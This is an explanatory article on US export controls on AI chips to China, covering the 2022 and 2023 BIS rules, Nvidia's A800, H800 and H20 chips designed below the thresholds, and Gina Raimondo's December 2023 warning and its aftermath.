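# Gina Raimondo's warning to Nvidia over AI chips redesigned for China

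## The first chip limits, Nvidia's A800 and H800, and the revised rule of October 2023

In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around an export limit and the chip still let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". She aimed the remark chiefly at Nvidia, the Californian company whose processors dominate AI training. Nvidia had already built two chips to fall within US limits on sales to China and was preparing another, the H20. The company had obeyed the law, and the dispute is over whether a chip designed to fall below the limit defeats its purpose, and what a regulator can do if it does.

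### Training, links between chips, and export licenses

The AI models at issue are very long lists of numbers, called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using data, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers. Nearly all the arithmetic in both consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a third. Graphics processors (GPUs), Nvidia's main product, do huge numbers of these operations at once.

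Training a large model takes far more than one GPU. A model with 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and Nvidia's A100, its leading data-center chip in mid-2022, holds at most 80. Developers therefore spread a model and its training data over hundreds or thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging partial results throughout training. The rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips is its interconnect bandwidth. When it is too low, expensive processors sit idle waiting for data. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own attached memory, is separate and matters a great deal for inference. Neither of the first two American chip rules limited memory bandwidth.

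Those rules came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls. BIS keeps a list of goods that exporters need a license to send to certain countries. Companies can apply for a license to send advanced chips to China, but BIS reviews most of these applications under a "presumption of denial", so the requirement works much like a ban.

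BIS normally creates a license requirement by publishing a rule, but it can also send a single company an is-informed letter, which requires a license for certain exports immediately, without a published rule or notice period. Lowenstein's *Trade Matters* (2022), a law firm's newsletter, traces this power to a section of the export regulations on military use, which lets BIS act when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach military users in China, Russia and a few other countries. The newsletter adds that BIS rarely uses such letters.

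On 26 August 2022, the US government imposed a license requirement, "effective immediately", on Nvidia's exports of the A100 and H100 to China and Russia, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The H100, the A100's successor, was not yet on sale. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed, as Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100* reported. It put at risk about $400 million of the sales Nvidia expected that quarter. The government eased the restrictions within days. According to PC Gamer's *US orders Nvidia to halt sale of $400M worth of GPUs*, it authorized the exports Nvidia needed to finish developing the H100 and let the company keep its Hong Kong logistics running until September 2023.

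### The 2022 rule and the chips below it

Six weeks after the letter, on 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule that applied to every exporter. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites as reasons China's use of advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons, and to monitor its citizens. The chip limits took effect on 21 October.

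A chip needed a license for China only if it met two conditions together. The *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), from the official who ran export administration at BIS, puts the performance condition at 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the speed by the length of the numbers gives the threshold in the form that BIS used:

300 × 16 = 4,800

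The other condition was an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes a second. According to *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, this meant the total in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs. Traffic between a chip and its own working memory did not count.

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, a fast processor and very fast links. Kendler told exporters that BIS had "scoped these measures narrowly" to spare ordinary commerce, and had written them to reach only the most advanced chips in existence. A fast processor with modest links might be meant for graphics or small jobs, whereas supercomputer builders want one with very fast links. But in the same presentation she cited the administration's wider aim for such technologies, to hold "as large of a lead as possible" over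 competitors. The two aims were in tension, and the two-part test favored the narrower one. A chip that missed either condition was exempt, so a designer could choose which one to miss.

Nvidia chose to reduce the chips' interconnect speed. In November 2022 it announced the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, and followed it with the H800, a version of the H100 for the same market. Nvidia's published specifications for the fastest versions of the four chips show that little else had to change.

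| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 16-bit numbers (trillions of operations a second) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| Speed × bit length (2022 threshold: 4,800) | 4,992 | 4,992 | about 15,800 | about 15,800 |
| Interconnect bandwidth, GB/s (2022 threshold: 600) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| Area of the main die (mm²) | 826 | 826 | 814 | 814 |
| License needed for China under the 2022 rule | Yes | No | Yes | No |

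The A100 exactly met the interconnect threshold and exceeded the performance threshold by 4 percent, which suggests that BIS had set both with that chip in mind. The A800's links were a third slower than the A100's, but its 16-bit arithmetic was just as fast. The H800's links were 56 percent slower than the H100's. It could still calculate at more than three times the performance threshold, because that threshold applied only to chips that also met the interconnect threshold.

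Nvidia was open about this. It told the technology site The Verge in November 2022 that the A800 "meets the US Government's clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed that test (quoted in technology24foryou, 2023). The claim about programming mattered because the 2022 limit also covered chips that a user could set to reach 600 gigabytes a second. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also describe Nvidia as having "legally developed" chips below the thresholds.

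Kendler had said at the outset that BIS regularly reviewed its controls and would revise them as needed, and in May 2023 Nvidia warned investors that the government might extend the license requirement to the A800 and H800 at any time. The company argued that excessive or shifting controls would lead foreign customers to "design out" American parts. That July, the chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm presented the industry's case to senior officials in Washington. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, publicly asked the administration to hold off on further restrictions until it had consulted more widely about their effects.

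BIS was meanwhile reviewing 43 public comments on the 2022 rule. In one, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign producers, including Chinese ones, would fill any gap left by American suppliers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put only US companies at a disadvantage, and that it meant to keep its own as focused as possible. It also consulted its technical advisory committees, through which industry gives it expert advice, on new parameters for the chip limits. The new parameters were nonetheless much stricter.

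### How the 2023 rule works

BIS released the revised rule on 17 October 2023. Its most direct response to the A800 and H800 was to drop interconnect bandwidth as a test. CSET points out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that parameter. Whether a chip is controlled now depends on its total processing performance, its performance density, and whether it is meant for data centers.

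Total processing performance (TPP) is the old performance measure with a tighter definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets it out as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions a second. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so anyone with a data sheet can skip the doubling and multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. Many chips run faster on shorter numbers. In that case the exporter works out the TPP at each length and takes the highest result. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits therefore scores the same 4,800 as one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits. Exporters must also ignore the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many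 zeros. Nvidia advertises the H100 at almost 2,000 trillion 16-bit operations on that basis, and only the 989 in the table counts.

Performance density divides this figure by the size of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

A die is a single piece of silicon. The applicable area includes all logic dies with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that manufacturers generally use in processes of 16 nanometers and below. According to CSET, Kendler later clarified that on-die memory, or cache, counts toward the area, but separate stacks of memory do not. Otherwise a designer could have lowered the calculated density by placing more memory beside the processor.

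The rule combines the measures as follows.

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 4,800 or more | Any | License |
| Data center | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License |
| Data center | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Data center | 1,600 or more (below 4,800) | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
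| Other | 4,800 or more | Any | Advance notice to BIS |
| Other | Under 4,800 | Any | No requirement under this rule |

Giving advance notice is less demanding than applying for a license. The exporter describes the sale, and the government has 25 days to decide whether it can go ahead or needs a license.

The rule considers density because BIS feared that Chinese buyers would respond to a pure performance limit by purchasing more, smaller data-center chips that together equaled the restricted ones. Lowering the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 would have prevented this, but CSET notes that it would also have restricted discontinued data-center chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. Density separates the chips BIS was worried about from these others, because a modern design does more arithmetic per square millimeter. For example, a data-center chip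 with a TPP of 2,000 on a 300 mm² die has a density of 6.7 and needs a license. At 500 mm² the density is 4 and the exporter must give notice; at 800 mm² it is 2.5 and neither is required. A manufacturer can't put several small chips on one circuit board and have each judged alone, because the calculations apply to the whole board.

The data-center criterion protects the gaming market. It depends on whether a company has "designed or marketed" the chip for data centers, and CSET expects officials to look at features such as high-bandwidth connectors as well as press releases and data sheets. Nvidia's RTX 4090 falls under the notice procedure because it is a gaming card with a performance score above 4,800.

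The A800 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. Its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04, above the threshold of 5.92. Either result alone would trigger the license requirement. The H800 far exceeds both thresholds, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of about 19.4. The rule now treats both chips the same as the A100 and H100, because the calculation no longer includes the one feature that distinguished them.

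The lower band is meant to catch chips slowed just enough to clear the license lines. If Nvidia had slowed the A800 by 4 percent, its TPP would have dipped just under 4,800 and its density to about 5.8, which clears both lines. A single cut-off would have given Nvidia a reason to do this. Under the 2023 rule, the slowed chip lands in the notice band, where BIS can review each proposed sale and stop it. To clear both bands on a die of that size, Nvidia would have had to bring the TPP below 2,400, giving up more than half of the chip's computing performance. That is a far greater sacrifice than slower links, but a designer can calculate it in advance, and it does not reduce memory bandwidth.

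### The reasons BIS gave, and an early start

In explaining the change, BIS wrote that it had studied the effects of the 2022 rule and learned that some chips the rule didn't cover could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips it restricted. It credited this finding to open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community, and gave no measurements with it. BIS was worried about the training of the most advanced models, which it linked to uncrewed combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks.

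The finding is plausible on the specifications alone. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100 on the low-precision numbers used in AI training, and its slower links slow training only to the extent that chips have to wait for one another. Engineers can reduce the waiting by scheduling transfers while the processors are doing other work, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained a leading model on H800s. How close the H800 comes to the H100 therefore depends on the model, the number of chips and the skill of the programmers. In 2022 BIS had treated link speed as a good way to identify dangerous chips, but a year later it had concluded that this test let too many through.

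The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the press release that accompanied the rule, presents the density threshold as a way to "preempt future workarounds" and quotes Raimondo on the need to "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions". BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, so it also extended the controls to more than 40 further countries and, anywhere in the world, to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

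The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, according to the Federal Register, the government's official journal (the press release gave the 16th). On the day the rule was released, Nvidia (2023) told investors that the new license requirement covered the A100, A800, H100, H800 and several other products. The company said it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because worldwide demand was strong.

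On 23 October, 25 days before the rule's official start, the government told Nvidia that the license requirement applied immediately to its data-center chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023), which reported the company's filing of the following day, lists the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. Nvidia could otherwise have shipped A800s and H800s to China without a license during those 25 days. BIS had explained in the new rule that long delays let Chinese buyers stockpile. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, still repeated that the company expected no meaningful near-term effect, as Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips* reported.

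Nvidia disclosed in its *2024 Annual Report* (2024) that it had received no licenses to ship the chips on that list to China and no approvals for Chinese customers through the notice procedure. It was working instead on data-center products for which "the USG does not require a license or advance notice", meaning chips below both the license thresholds and the lower band.

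## Raimondo's warning and Nvidia's answer, November and December 2023

### Three chips below the new thresholds

On 9 November, 23 days after BIS released the 2023 rule, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that Nvidia had samples of three new data-center chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, and would begin mass production within a month. The three analysts, who work for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, had thought that the rule closed every loophole. They now described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on both peak performance and performance density.

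Published specifications support that description. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) lists the chips' speeds, and *NVIDIA GH100*, from the hardware database TechPowerUp, gives the area of the die that the H20 shares with the H100. The table's TPP and performance density follow from these figures, with a bit length of 8.

| | H20 | L20 | L2 | H100, for comparison |
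|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed on 8-bit numbers (trillions of operations a second) | 296 | 239 | 193 | 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 1,912 | 1,544 | about 15,800 |
| Die area (mm²) | 814 | 609 | not needed | 814 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 3.14 | not needed | 19.4 |
| Memory (GB) | 96 | 48 | 24 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 864 | 300 | 3,350 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 64 | 64 | 900 |
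| Threshold it stays just under | TPP of 2,400 | Density of 3.2 | TPP of 1,600 | None |

The H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400, the point at which a data-center chip of its density requires advance notice to BIS. Its density must also stay below 3.2, which at a TPP of 2,368 requires a die larger than 740 mm². Nvidia met both conditions by disabling part of the H100's die, which lowers the TPP and leaves the area unchanged. A benchmark entry described in Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* suggests that the H20 uses 78 of the die's 144 processing blocks, compared with 132 in the fastest H100s. The H20 has 59 percent of the H100's blocks but only 15 percent of its speed, so Nvidia must also have slowed the AI arithmetic within each block.

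The L20 is built on a smaller die, and density limits its performance. With a die of 609 mm², a TPP of 1,949 would have raised its density to 3.2 and made the chip subject to the notice procedure. Nvidia kept the TPP to 1,912. The L2 probably uses a still smaller die, which would make a low density hard to reach, but the rule applies no density test to a chip with a TPP below 1,600, and the L2's is 1,544.

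BIS had dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test, so Nvidia no longer had any reason to slow the links between chips. The H20's links run as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's.

The H20's memory is faster than the H100's, which matters for inference. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory and performs about two operations with each. Suppose that a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, all used for every token. The H20 can read those 70 gigabytes about 57 times a second, so it can give a single user at most 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100. The arithmetic takes either chip less than a thousandth of a second per token, so the H100's far greater computing speed is mostly unused. The H20's 19 percent advantage in this simple calculation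 is close to the "over 20%" that Patel and colleagues gave for inference with large language models.

The advantage depends on how the operator runs the chip. When a chip serves many users together, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. On the same assumptions, the H20 reaches the limit of its computing speed at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. Long conversations make memory speed matter more again, because the chip must also reread stored data about each user's text. Training processes thousands of tokens for each reading of the parameters, so its speed usually depends on computing speed, and the H100 computes 6.7 times as fast as the H20.

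### Raimondo's remarks of 2 December

Raimondo spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in Simi Valley, California, in a half-hour conversation moderated by Morgan Brennan of CNBC, which the Reagan Foundation's agenda (2023) lists for 9 a.m. The YouTube video was removed within days, but the organizers released the recording as a podcast, Reagan Forum's *The Honorable Gina M. Raimondo* (2023), on 20 December. Press reports from the time agree on her main sentences, and some include remarks that others omit.

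Raimondo first complained about how export controls had traditionally worked. Commerce drew a "cutline", she said, and companies like Nvidia made a new chip "just below" it. *Nvidia in talks with Biden administration about AI chip sales to China*, a Reuters report carried by the South China Morning Post, quotes her as then saying, "That's not productive." She warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular cut line and the chip enabled China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

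Reports differed on how directly Raimondo was targeting Nvidia. Bloomberg's Martin (2023), in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*, wrote that she "called out" the company, but Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023) reported that she did not want to single it out and had offered it as an example. The two accounts are compatible. She may have meant to warn the whole industry, but Nvidia was the company preparing three new chips for China.

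Raimondo acknowledged that the controls cost companies money. Martin quotes her as saying that some chief executives in the audience had been "a little cranky" with her over the lost revenue, and adding, "Such is life." She also had an answer to Nvidia's argument that controls would drive foreign customers to design products without American parts. If American companies were not selling to China in ten years, she said, it would be because China itself wanted to replace them.

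Raimondo wanted to replace the old method with a "continuous dialogue" in which government engineers would go "toe-to-toe" with those of the companies. According to Asia Financial's *Raimondo’s Nvidia Chip Warning, Vow of Firmer Curbs Irks China*, officials would tell companies which uses they intended to deny China. She said the national security goal was "to have no AI special sauce in your chip". Without that dialogue, she said in remarks quoted by Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*, "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line." The government would make its intentions clear, "and then industry needs to comply."

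A system like this needs officials who can judge chip designs as they appear, so it costs more to run than a published threshold, which companies can apply themselves. Raimondo said that BIS was short of money. Its budget was $200 million, "like the cost of a few fighter jets", and Breaking Defense's *‘Game on’* also reports her saying that it had been the same ten years earlier. About 100 of the bureau's staff worked on semiconductors, and its caseload was growing faster than before.

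The Chinese foreign ministry objected to the speech, and its spokesman, Wang Wenbin, contrasted it with President Biden's assurance that the United States did not intend to halt China's technological progress. In the American debate, some observers quoted by The Japan Times thought Raimondo's comments "felt like a turning point".

### Nvidia's reply and the interviews of 11 December

Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, had told investors in November that about a quarter of data-center revenue came from countries under the controls, according to Fox Business' *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*. Data-center revenue was $14.5 billion in the latest quarter, so about $3.6 billion was exposed. She expected sales to those countries to fall sharply in the following quarter, but growth elsewhere to more than offset the decline.

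Nvidia did not argue with Raimondo in public. On Monday 4 December a spokesperson said that the company was working with the government and, "following the government's clear guidelines", preparing compliant data-center products for customers worldwide. The word "clear" implied Nvidia's case, that the government had published limits and the company was designing products to meet them.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took the same position in Singapore on 6 December. He told a news conference that the company had been working "very closely" with Washington and planned "a new set of products that comply with the new regulations", according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail. He declined to confirm a report that Nvidia had delayed the launch of one of them until early 2024. Data Center Knowledge's *Nvidia Sees Huawei as Formidable AI Chipmaking Rival, CEO Says* (2023) reported him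 as saying that China had usually provided about 20 percent of sales and that the company would continue to follow trade rules "perfectly".

Huang also called Huawei, the Chinese technology group, a formidable competitor. Huawei was already ahead of anything Nvidia could freely sell in China on TPP, the measure BIS had chosen. Figures from the research firm Bernstein, quoted in *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*, give Huawei's Ascend 910B a TPP of 5,120, more than twice the H20's. But TPP does not account for memory or link speed. The 910B has only 64 gigabytes of memory, and Chiao puts its total link speed at 392 gigabytes a second, less than half the H20's.

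Raimondo discussed the subject again in two interviews on 11 December. She told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China", because most such chips would serve commercial purposes. She made an exception for "the most sophisticated, highest-processing power AI chips", which China could use to train frontier models, the most advanced kind. She had spoken to Huang a week earlier, within days of the forum, and said he was "crystal clear" that Nvidia wanted to know the rules and did not want to break them. The Cyprus Mail's version of the story also quoted her as saying, "Obviously they want to sell as many chips as possible."

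Raimondo told Bloomberg that Commerce was examining Nvidia's three new chips. The department looked at "every spec of every new chip" to make sure that none violated the export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Looking Into Nvidia's AI Chips for China, Raimondo Says* (2023). She called Nvidia "a good partner", and Mujtaba's *US Commerce Secretary Calls NVIDIA A "Good Partner"* also quotes her as saying, "They share information."

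Tom's Hardware's *US Govt softens stance on Nvidia selling AI GPUs to China* treated the Reuters interview as a partial retreat. Raimondo had softened her tone and also narrowed her objection. Her speech, taken literally, threatened controls on any redesigned chip that let China "do AI", which would include even the L2, an AI chip with about a tenth of the H100's TPP. In the interviews she limited her concern to chips powerful enough to train frontier models, which was also how BIS had justified the October rule. On this reading, she had gone beyond her department's policy on 2 December and returned to it nine days later.

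Raimondo's remarks on 11 December did not rule out controlling a chip that met the published limits but still worried her, and she did not say that the H20 was acceptable. The narrower standard leaves the H20's status unclear. A single H20 is a poor training chip, but a developer can match one H100's arithmetic with seven of them, and the H20's fast links suit it to large clusters. BIS had added the density test to prevent such combining. Tom's Hardware called the warning premature because the H20's performance fell significantly below the restrictions. It was well below the license threshold of 4,800 but very close to the lower threshold.

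### A published number or a stated purpose

Huang's request to know the rules and Raimondo's complaint about lines point to two ways of writing an export control. With a published numerical limit, a company can check a design before spending money on it, but it can also design a chip that falls just under the limit. A control based on purpose covers a redesigned chip whatever its specifications, but the company may not know whether the chip is allowed until officials decide.

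Dylan Dean, a software engineer, defended the published threshold in The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*. He argued that by setting a threshold, the United States tells companies it accepts the export of whatever falls below it. Commerce had already banned one set of chips designed to meet its requirements, and Raimondo was now calling it unproductive for Nvidia to respect the rules again. Dean thought that if she banned the H20, Nvidia would lose design work and manufacturing, along with revenue it could have put into better chips. He also thought "vague threats of regulation" would unsettle investment in American AI.

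Dean is right about what companies can infer from a threshold, and no company could have planned around the phrase "do AI". Other parts of his argument are weaker. He describes Raimondo as threatening any chip "too close to the threshold", but leaves out her condition that the chip must enable AI. Nvidia also knew that the limits could change, and had told investors so. And because the H20 reuses the H100's die, a ban would probably cost the company more in unsold stock than in wasted design work.

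Raimondo had support from within the industry. The head of Cerebras, an American AI chipmaker, had called Nvidia's redesigns "Un-American" the month before, as Tom's Hardware recalled in its report on the speech. Cerebras competes with Nvidia, so its chief executive was not neutral. The H20 itself is a better argument for a purpose standard. Its main strength is memory bandwidth, which was not one of the two quantities BIS had chosen to measure. Officials free to consider the whole chip could have taken it into account.

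It is hard to tell from a chip what it will be used for. The same processor can recommend videos or help train a frontier model, and its maker may not know which use a customer intends. Raimondo's wording moved from one standard to another in nine days. The H20 clearly falls under the first standard but only arguably under the second.

The 2023 rule already combined fixed thresholds with case-by-case judgment, since officials would review each sale in the notice band. CSET pointed out that nobody outside the government knew what standard they would apply to China. Nvidia designed all three chips to fall below that band, giving up more computing performance than the license thresholds alone required so that it would not have to depend on officials' judgment. That choice suggests that Nvidia valued certainty more than the extra performance, and so was unlikely to welcome a system based entirely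 on discretion.

Later proposals mostly tried to improve the numerical thresholds. *All In* (2023), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, had noted that BIS set its density threshold of 5.92 just under the A100's 6.04. A limit fitted to an existing chip can miss the strengths of the next one. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested making memory bandwidth a third parameter, or controlling any data-center chip packaged with the kinds of fast memory that BIS by then restricted when sold separately. A 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP, the congressional committee on competition with China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" that would move with current technology, and a cap on China's total computing power. Companies would still have a numerical limit to work with under either plan, though the committee's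 would change over time.

### How BIS could act the next day

BIS could legally have carried out Raimondo's threat by sending Nvidia another is-informed letter, like the one of August 2022. The notice procedure did not apply, since all three chips fell below its thresholds.

A letter restricts only the company that receives it, so a rival could keep selling a similar chip until it got one too. A letter also needs a legal ground. For the H20, the Institute for Progress proposed using a rule against supplying chips for supercomputers in China, while the older ground was the risk of military use. Both grounds concern what the buyer will do with the chip, which can't be established by showing that the chip is close to a threshold.

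BIS could bind every exporter at once by issuing an interim final rule, which can take effect immediately, with public comment afterwards. BIS had issued both the 2022 and the 2023 rules in this form, and Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) describes the government using one for a later set of chip controls. But officials must first agree on the new limits and draft them. That work had taken a year after the 2022 rule, and by the Institute for Progress's count the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government stopped its sale.

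The government did not impose a license requirement on the H20 until April 2025.

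## The H20 on sale, from 2024 to the license requirement of April 2025

The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, 16 months after Raimondo's speech and 11 weeks after she left office. Her department had never carried out the threat against the chip, and Nvidia probably sold about a million H20s to Chinese customers while she was secretary.

### A million chips

The 2023 rule hurt Nvidia's Chinese business before the H20 arrived. Fortune (2024) reported that China accounted for a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data-center revenue in the quarter to January 2024, down from as much as a fourth. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* reported total data-center revenue of about $18.4 billion, up 27 percent from the previous quarter. A 5 percent share of that would be about $0.9 billion. In the previous quarter, sales to China and the other countries under the controls were about $3.6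 billion.

Nvidia said on its February earnings call, reproduced by CapEdge, that it had started shipping alternatives that did not need a license. The H20 went on sale in volume that spring at $12,000 to $13,000 each. *Nvidia set to make 12bn from AI chip sales in China* (2024), a Financial Times report carried by the Irish Times in July, cites analysts' forecasts that Nvidia would deliver more than a million over the coming months. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to sell only about 550,000 of its Ascend 910B over the same period, because Huawei and its manufacturers were struggling to make enough. The 910B has more than twice the H20's TPP, but Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis judged the H20 "a decent bit ahead" in practice because of its memory. Most Chinese AI companies had also built their models on Nvidia's software, and switching would have been slow and expensive.

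It is uncertain how closely sales matched those forecasts, because Nvidia's accounts give its revenue from China but not the H20's share of it. Revenue from Chinese customers rose from $10.3 billion in the year to January 2024 to $17 billion the following year. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, presumes that the "vast majority" of the $17 billion came from the H20 and gives reported shipments of 1 million. At the prices above, a million chips would account for about three-quarters of that revenue. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* attributes a similar number to SemiAnalysis, but as an estimate of how many H20s Nvidia made, most of which probably went to China. Because the forecast and the later count both rest partly on SemiAnalysis's work, their agreement is weak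 confirmation.

A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s in arithmetic speed and about 1.2 million in memory bandwidth. For comparison, the world's largest cluster in early 2025, run by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, had 200,000 H100s.

### Why the Biden administration left the H20 alone

No official in the Biden administration appears to have explained publicly why it did not control the H20, so the reasons must be inferred from officials' general statements about the controls and from what BIS did instead.

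The most likely reason is that officials were thinking about training. In December 2023 Raimondo said the purpose of controlling GPUs was to "stop China from developing frontier artificial intelligence models", a remark quoted in The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls* (2024). Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, described the purpose in similar terms in January 2025, at an event transcribed in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. He spoke at length about the chip rules but never mentioned the H20. The chip had 15 percent of the H100's speed, so anyone who judged chips by their value for training had little reason to worry about it. Some later accounts treat Raimondo as having approved the chip. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* has her saying that American firms "can,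 will and should sell AI chips" like the H20, but the guide added the words "like the H20".

On 2 December 2024, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. Two days later, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) welcomed the change in a letter to Raimondo as a further obstacle to China's own chipmaking. But the Institute for Progress pointed out that the new limits applied to memory sold separately, not to chips already packaged with it. Any Chinese company could still buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of this memory attached, even though Huawei could no longer legally import the memory for its own processors. By that point, ignorance of memory's importance can't explain the omission, although officials may still have thought of memory mainly as something Chinese chipmakers lacked.

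A shortage of staff may have contributed. Estevez repeated Raimondo's complaint about BIS's flat budget and said licensing work had at least doubled since 2010. Yet BIS could still write large rules on other subjects. In its last seven weeks the administration issued the December rule and several more, including one on AI chip exports to most of the world.

Changing a threshold also took more than a decision by Raimondo. Estevez recalled Sunday phone calls with the commerce secretary and the national security adviser about "the minutia of the parameter of some export control rule". Raimondo's statement "I'm going to control it" made the process sound quicker and more personal than it was.

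Estevez's remarks suggest that officials did not spare the H20 to keep Huawei from taking the market. Allen, who was interviewing him, argued that Chinese factories could make so few chips that "the alternative to American AI chips is no AI chips", and Estevez agreed. If Allen was right, a ban would have left many Chinese buyers with nothing to replace the H20. Officials may have given some weight to Nvidia's revenue, since Estevez also said that damaging an American company so badly that it stopped innovating would itself be a security risk.

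Press reports don't settle whether the Biden administration was preparing limits on the H20. In *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, published by NPR on 9 April 2025, Feng and Allyn (2025) wrote that such limits had been "in the works for months", but that work could have begun under either Biden or Trump.

### Raimondo's "fool's errand"

A month before leaving office, Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'* (Ward and Fitch, 2024) reports that she still thought it important to keep sensitive technology from Beijing but considered export controls little more than "speed bumps". The article also quotes her as saying that the CHIPS and Science Act, the $53 billion program to subsidize American chipmaking and research, "matters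 more than export controls".

She had sounded different earlier in the year. In March she promised to do whatever was necessary to keep cutting-edge chips from China and said the controls might tighten (Calonzo and Heijmans, 2024, *U.S. will 'do whatever it takes' to curb China's access*). In April she dismissed the processor in Huawei's newest phone as "years behind what we have" (Hawkins and Diaz, 2024, *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*).

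When an audience member asked Estevez whether Raimondo was calling his bureau's strategy foolish, he answered that she had meant to stress investment at home, and that nobody argued harder than she did for BIS's budget. He discussed the remark again in June 2026, in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He said he and Raimondo both believed there was "a time limit" on the controls, which were useful until China could make something as good.

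Estevez was defending his own record, but his explanation is coherent, because Raimondo could believe both that a delay was worth having and that it would end. The stated goal had changed, however. In December 2023 she wanted to stop China from developing frontier models; 13 months later Estevez said of the same question, "The realistic answer is no." The weaker goal makes speed more important, because a control meant to delay China loses value every month that a capable chip stays on sale.

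### DeepSeek's H800s

In the same month as the Journal interview, DeepSeek released V3, a language model trained on H800s. Its technical report puts the training at 2,788,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. Spread across the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek said it used, that is 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the training cost $5.6 million.

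CSIS stresses that that figure excludes the hundreds of experiments before the final run. It also excludes what DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent on hardware. SemiAnalysis estimated that they had spent $1.63 billion on servers alone, and believed they had about 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 H100s. Nvidia could never legally sell the H100 in China. DeepSeek's use of H800s for V3 is still credible, because many of its methods make sense mainly for chips with slow links.

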